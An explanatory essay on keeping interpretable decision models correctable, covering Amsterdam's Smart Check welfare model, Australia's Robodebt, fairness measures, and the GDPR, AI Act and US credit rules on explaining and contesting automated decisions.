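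The clearest practical result is that assisted editing took less than half as long as manual editing. It also produced more accurate models on both datasets. In a simulation of the heart disease task, the researchers estimated that someone would have to label 148 cases, which would take about 16 minutes, for ordinary fine-tuning to match the edited model on the guideline data. A bank could use a tool like this to collect its experts' knowledge quickly, but it would still have to test the edited model on its own applicants.

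### The people decided about

Applicants, patients and defendants don't choose whether to use a model. They may want an explanation of its decision, may or may not accept it, and may be able to spot an error in it. Researchers often measure acceptance, but an explanation that increases it doesn't necessarily help anyone find errors.

ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes an experiment by researchers in Dublin. They asked 859 British adults to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told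 how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Most of the effect on trust came from participants' feeling that the court had shown respect.

Respect is a good reason to explain a decision, but the press release reports no test of whether people could recognise a wrong ruling, and appeals are one of the main ways courts discover their mistakes. Suppose 20 people have lost their cases because of a wrong ruling. If half of them appeal, 10 wrong rulings get a second hearing. If an explanation lowers the appeal rate to 40% for correct and wrong rulings alike, only 8 get one. A better experiment would give some participants a ruling with an error in it, such as someone else's criminal record, and compare how the explanation affects appeals against correct and wrong rulings. A good explanation should reduce appeals only against correct rulings.

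The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human administrator with a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of a wrongful refusal of benefits. Many accepted a small loss of accuracy for a faster decision, but people who receive welfare benefits were significantly more reluctant than others. Their reluctance seems reasonable, since they are the ones who would lose the money.

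People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An agency that consults the general public, or its own staff, will therefore probably get too favourable an answer. Being able to appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly. In Britain, many participants preferred human caseworkers even if the AI was just as fast and accurate. The choices were hypothetical, and people might react differently to a real system, but the results suggest that an agency can't rely on an appeals procedure to gain claimants' trust.

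A right of appeal is still valuable if it corrects wrong decisions, whether or not it makes people trust the system. How well it corrects them depends partly on what the explanation contains. An applicant in the fourth income band who is told only that income and a missed payment were the main factors has no reason to suspect a fault, but will probably suspect one if told that a lower income would have got the loan. The bank could test both explanations on people like its applicants, with and without the fault in the model, and count how many question correct decisions and how many question wrong ones.

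## Keeping a model correctable once it is in use

An officer who overrides a refusal, or an applicant who wins an appeal, corrects only that decision. The fault stays in the model until someone who can change it learns of the problem and acts. Amsterdam stopped a faulty welfare model after a few months, but Australia used a faulty welfare rule for more than four years, even though the rule was simple enough for anyone to check with a calculator.

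### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, an EBM meant to take over the caseworker's first check, flag fewer people and be right more often. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

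Journalists later obtained the model and had the city run their tests on its data. Their analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, describes a first trial on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women.

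The city then reweighted the training data by nationality and retrained the model. In the standard version of this method, each case gets the weight

$$\frac{\text{share of cases in the group} \times \text{share of cases with the label}}{\text{share of cases with both}}$$

Suppose 300 of 1,000 past cases concern non-Western applicants. Caseworkers labelled 180 of these and 330 of the other 700 as worth investigating. The 180 labelled non-Western cases each get a weight of 0.3 × 0.51 / 0.18 = 0.85, and the 120 without the label get 1.23. Among the other applicants, the 330 labelled cases get 1.08 and the remaining 370 get 0.93. After weighting, 51% of each group has the label, so the training data no longer link nationality to it.

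This removed almost all of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the trial data. The city then used the model on real applications for about three months in 2023, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024.

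### Why the pilot failed

Several things went wrong at once, and they had different effects.

The labels were unreliable because they recorded whether an application was "investigation worthy", which the city admitted staff could interpret subjectively. Reweighting removed a prejudice if caseworkers had been too quick to apply the label to migrants, but it removed useful information if migrants' applications really did contain more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch. Nobody could tell which was true, because the labels were the only record of which applications deserved investigation.

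The training cases also differed from the applicants. More than half had the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. A model trained on such data gives applicants scores that are far too high. The city flagged anyone with a score above 0.56, or odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. If half the training cases had the label but only 7% of applicants deserved it, the real odds at that score would be 1.27 × 7/93 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. About ten of every eleven flags just above the threshold would then be wrong. To flag only people with a real probability above 56%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. These numbers are only a guide, because the true share among applicants is unknown, but they explain why investigations rose. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

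The threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause. Chance may be part of the reason, since the pilot covered fewer than 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women and 80 men wrongly flagged. That difference of 18 has a standard error of about 13, so it could easily be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same ratio would give a difference of almost three standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance. The city was right to take the result seriously, but it is weaker evidence of a reversal than the headlines suggest.

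### Measures of fairness that conflict

The city also had to choose what "fair" meant. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports published error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, from which the counts per 1,000 people follow:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, according to staff | 470 | 597 |
| Flagged by the model | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
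| Wrong flags as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag on a Dutch applicant is more often a mistake, so the model is unfair to Dutch applicants when wrong flags are measured as a share of people flagged. It is unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the other two measures. The city chose to measure wrong flags as a share of all applicants, in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

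This choice has a weakness. The city would have met its standard exactly by cutting the wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants from 177 to 137 per 1,000. But only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so 34% of that group would still have faced a needless investigation, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants in the same position. This percentage, shown in the last row of the table, is the one that matters to someone who has filled in the form correctly.

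The measures conflict because they are linked. Let p be the share of a group that is worth investigating, FDR the share of flags that are wrong, TPR the share of cases worth investigating that the model catches, and FPR the share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags. Then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \times \text{TPR}$$

The first factor is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch ones. If the model's flags were equally reliable in both groups and it caught the same share of real problems in each, it would still flag innocent non-Dutch applicants 1.67 times as often as innocent Dutch ones. This gap would disappear only if the model made no wrong flags or p were the same in both groups.

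A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it writes that reducing the gap on one measure always widens it on another. But that trade-off did occur in Amsterdam, where the gap in the share of wrong flags grew after reweighting. The values of p come from the caseworkers' labels, so if those labels were biased, part of the apparent conflict between the measures comes from that bias.

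### A readable model that the city corrected like an opaque one

Smart Check was readable, but the city corrected it by changing the training data, as it would have corrected a neural network. Retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the fault. The model had already treated parents and other applicants differently, and retraining widened that gap. The city missed this because it hadn't checked for differences between people with and without children.

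Editing the curves might have been better. There was no curve for nationality, but the bias came through inputs that differ between the groups. In an additive model without pair terms, the gap between two groups' average scores is the sum of the gaps in each input's average contribution. Suppose that, among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Western people score 0.50 higher on average. If the number of addresses accounts for 0.30 of this, earlier benefits for 0.15 and the other 13 inputs for 0.05, the city can start with the number of addresses. It can ask its staff whether people who move often make more mistakes on the form, or whether migrants simply have to move more. In the second case, it can flatten that curve and leave the others unchanged.

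This wouldn't always work. Each of the 15 inputs might contribute a little to the gap, or the number of addresses might predict both nationality and real mistakes. Even then, the city would have known what it was giving up. Reweighting instead changed all the curves at once, without anyone having to decide which was wrong.

Some people had objected long before the pilot. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop inputs such as age. In March 2022 it asked the city to end the project, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and checking everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave a bias against migrant women, or against those in certain districts. Neither the council nor de Zwart had the power to stop the model, but Groot Wassink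 did, and stopped it once the pilot's results were in.

The project's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The decision also had a drawback, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. Still, the people running the pilot had said in advance that they would judge it on bias and performance, they measured both, and the results reached someone who could act on them.

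### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. It contained no learned model, only a rule that officials had written:

1. A program compared the yearly income in a person's tax records with the income that the person had reported every two weeks while on benefits.
2. If the two didn't match, the government asked the person to explain, which could mean finding payslips that were several years old.
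3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't prove the real figures, the program spread the income evenly over the period, recalculated the benefits and demanded the difference.

Spreading the income evenly is harmless for someone with a steady wage, but it can create a false debt for anyone else. Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. They then lose their job, earn nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receive A$500 each time.

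The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 over the 26 fortnights. On that income the person would have been entitled to only 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a debt of A$5,850, when the person actually owes nothing.

The scheme demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people on this basis. Recipients saw the fault as soon as they compared the letter with their payslips, and staff who handled the cases warned their managers. The royal commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt.

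The ministers and senior officials who could stop the rule had promised large savings from it. The proposal that went to the cabinet left out the lawyers' doubts. The tribunal could cancel individual debts but had no power to end the rule. The government did not appeal against Carney's decisions, so no higher court had to rule on averaging. Because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions, other recipients couldn't cite them. Averaging ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a recipient, that such a debt was unlawful.

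A successful appeal under Robodebt corrected one person's debt but left the rule unchanged, just as a radiologist's correction to one patient's X-ray score doesn't stop the model from making the same mistake with the next patient. The scheme also relied on people to correct its mistakes, and those who had lost their payslips or were too ill to argue had to pay. The rule was easy to read, but the people who understood its fault had no power to change it, and those who did have that power had reasons not to look for the fault.

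### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online loan. Such decisions are allowed only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Under a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A human who approves every score without thinking doesn't count as intervening. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

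The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, C-203/22, concerned the customer who was refused a €10 phone contract because of a credit score. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

The largest penalty for automated decisions came in August 2026. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had blocked drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions, which dated from 2018 to 2022. The case began with complaints from French drivers.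 *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the violation to a complete absence of human intervention.

Uber has appealed the fine. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts the fine at about 46% of the legal maximum and notes that the law does not forbid scoring or deactivating drivers. Uber could have kept the same software, however opaque, if a person had properly reviewed its results.

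This focus on human review can miss harm done before the final decision. Smart Check would probably have satisfied Article 22. In the process described in the city's Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate the application and a third would make the final decision. They were also trained not to rely too much on the model. These checks protected applicants from a wrongful refusal but not from a needless investigation, which was the harm the city was trying to reduce.

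The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes credit scoring, hiring and eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, stay alert to over-reliance, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A 2026 amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, postponed both requirements to 2 December 2027 for these uses. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

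Article 86, as worded on AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It belongs to a part of the Act that has applied since 2 August 2026, and the amendment didn't postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect until then.

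Even after that, Article 86 may add little. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that it is overshadowed by the GDPR's similar right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It could matter most for decisions like Amsterdam's, where a human makes the final decision and the GDPR's Article 22 may not apply. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC wants explanations to be good enough for people to use them to challenge decisions. A list of the main inputs will often not meet that standard.

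The amendment could also give private lenders a reason to keep a faulty model rather than replace it. The Act will cover systems already in use in December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Changing one value in an income curve is probably not a significant change, but replacing the whole model probably is.

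### What American law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to know the specific main reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said in 2022 that a lender can't use its model being too complex to explain as an excuse.

For point scores, the official commentary on the rules suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average and reporting the factors where the applicant did worst. This is easy with an additive model, but it can hide a fault. In the invented loan model, the average contribution of income over all 1,200 applicants is +0.04. The refused applicant in the fourth band gets −0.1, which should be about −0.45 but is still better than average. If a fifth of applicants have missed a payment, the average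 contribution of missed payments is 0.18, and this applicant gets 0.9. The letter will therefore give the missed payment as the reason, which is true but doesn't show the applicant that the income curve is wrong.

The Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. This can tell them more than the American letter does, but only if the lender shows the effect of a different income as well as the effect of removing the missed payment.

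| Law | Position in December 2026 | What it requires people to explain | What it lets people contest or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | In force | The procedure and principles actually applied | The person can contest the decision before a human |
| AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 | Nothing to the applicant, but overseers must be able to interpret the output | Overseers can override a result or stop the system |
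| AI Act, Article 86 | In force, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nothing directly |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | In force | The specific main reasons for a refusal | Nothing directly |

These laws don't require an interpretable model, but they make an opaque one riskier, because a lender has to give the real reasons for a decision and a post-hoc explanation may give the wrong ones. The owner of an EBM can read the reasons off its curves.

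The laws also focus much more on decisions than on models. A person who wins a challenge under Article 22 gets a new decision, but the article doesn't oblige the lender to look for other decisions with the same problem. Article 20 of the AI Act, which will also apply from December 2027, does require a developer to correct, disable or withdraw a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. But a bump in an income curve may be a mistake without breaking any law, so organisations need their own procedure.

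### A working procedure

An organisation should monitor its model's results by group. Before launch, it should choose its measures of fairness, record why it chose them, and set limits at which it will stop using the model. It should check groups that a correction isn't meant to help as well as those it is, because Amsterdam's correction hurt parents. It should also check combinations such as migrant women, where there are enough people to do so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrong-flag rates of 10% and 12.2%, an organisation needs about 3,200 people in each group. Amsterdam's pilot had fewer than 1,600 people in total. An organisation that can't wait for such numbers should at least treat an early difference as a reason to collect more data before expanding the system.

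The agency has to handle some cases without the model. If investigators look only at people the model flags, nobody learns whom it misses, so they should also check a small random sample of the others. The agency should also keep screening some applications the old way. Lighthouse Reports notes that Smart Check completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

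Monitoring by group requires knowing who belongs to which group, and privacy law makes this difficult for ethnicity and health. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment added (official text on EUR-Lex), lets developers and users of AI systems process such data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The article does not require users to process the data.

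For every case, the log should record the inputs, the model version, its advice, the final decision and the officer's reason for any override. The analyst can count overrides by band and input. Suppose officers override 5% of refusals in general but 4 of the 12 refusals in the fourth income band. If the rate in that band were also 5%, at least 4 overrides would occur about once in 450 times. An analyst who checks hundreds of bands will find a few such clusters by chance, so the analyst should examine the curve before deciding whether to change it. A lack of overrides is only weak evidence that the model is right, because officers may be following it without checking it.

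**Complaints need a route to the model's owner.** Someone has to check whether the mistake behind each successful complaint was in the applicant's data, the officer's judgement or the model. If it was in the model, the owner should find everyone else it affected, including people who never complained, and decide their cases again. This step was missing from Robodebt. It is possible only if the organisation keeps old versions of the model and the inputs for past cases. Complaints staff should report how many cases they passed on and what happened to them, so that a department can't quietly ignore unwelcome warnings.

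**Name who may edit or stop the model.** For the invented lender, the list could look like this:

| Action | Who may take it |
|---|---|
| Pause the model, for one group or for everyone | The credit analyst, the head of complaints or the head of lending, each acting alone |
| Edit a curve or the threshold | The credit analyst, with the approval of the head of lending |
| Restart the model after a pause | The risk committee, after seeing tests of the corrected version |
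| Decide past cases again | The head of complaints |

Pausing the model should be easier than restarting it, because a needless pause slows decisions for a few days, while a fault can harm people for years. At least one person who can pause the model should have no stake in its savings or profits. If a supplier owns the model, the contract has to give the lender these powers and set a deadline for corrections.

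A pause is also realistic only if the lender has enough trained staff to decide cases instead. It should measure their errors by group too. Finally, someone has to correct what the organisation has told the public. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still describes it as better than the staff at choosing whom to investigate, and fairer to almost every group.
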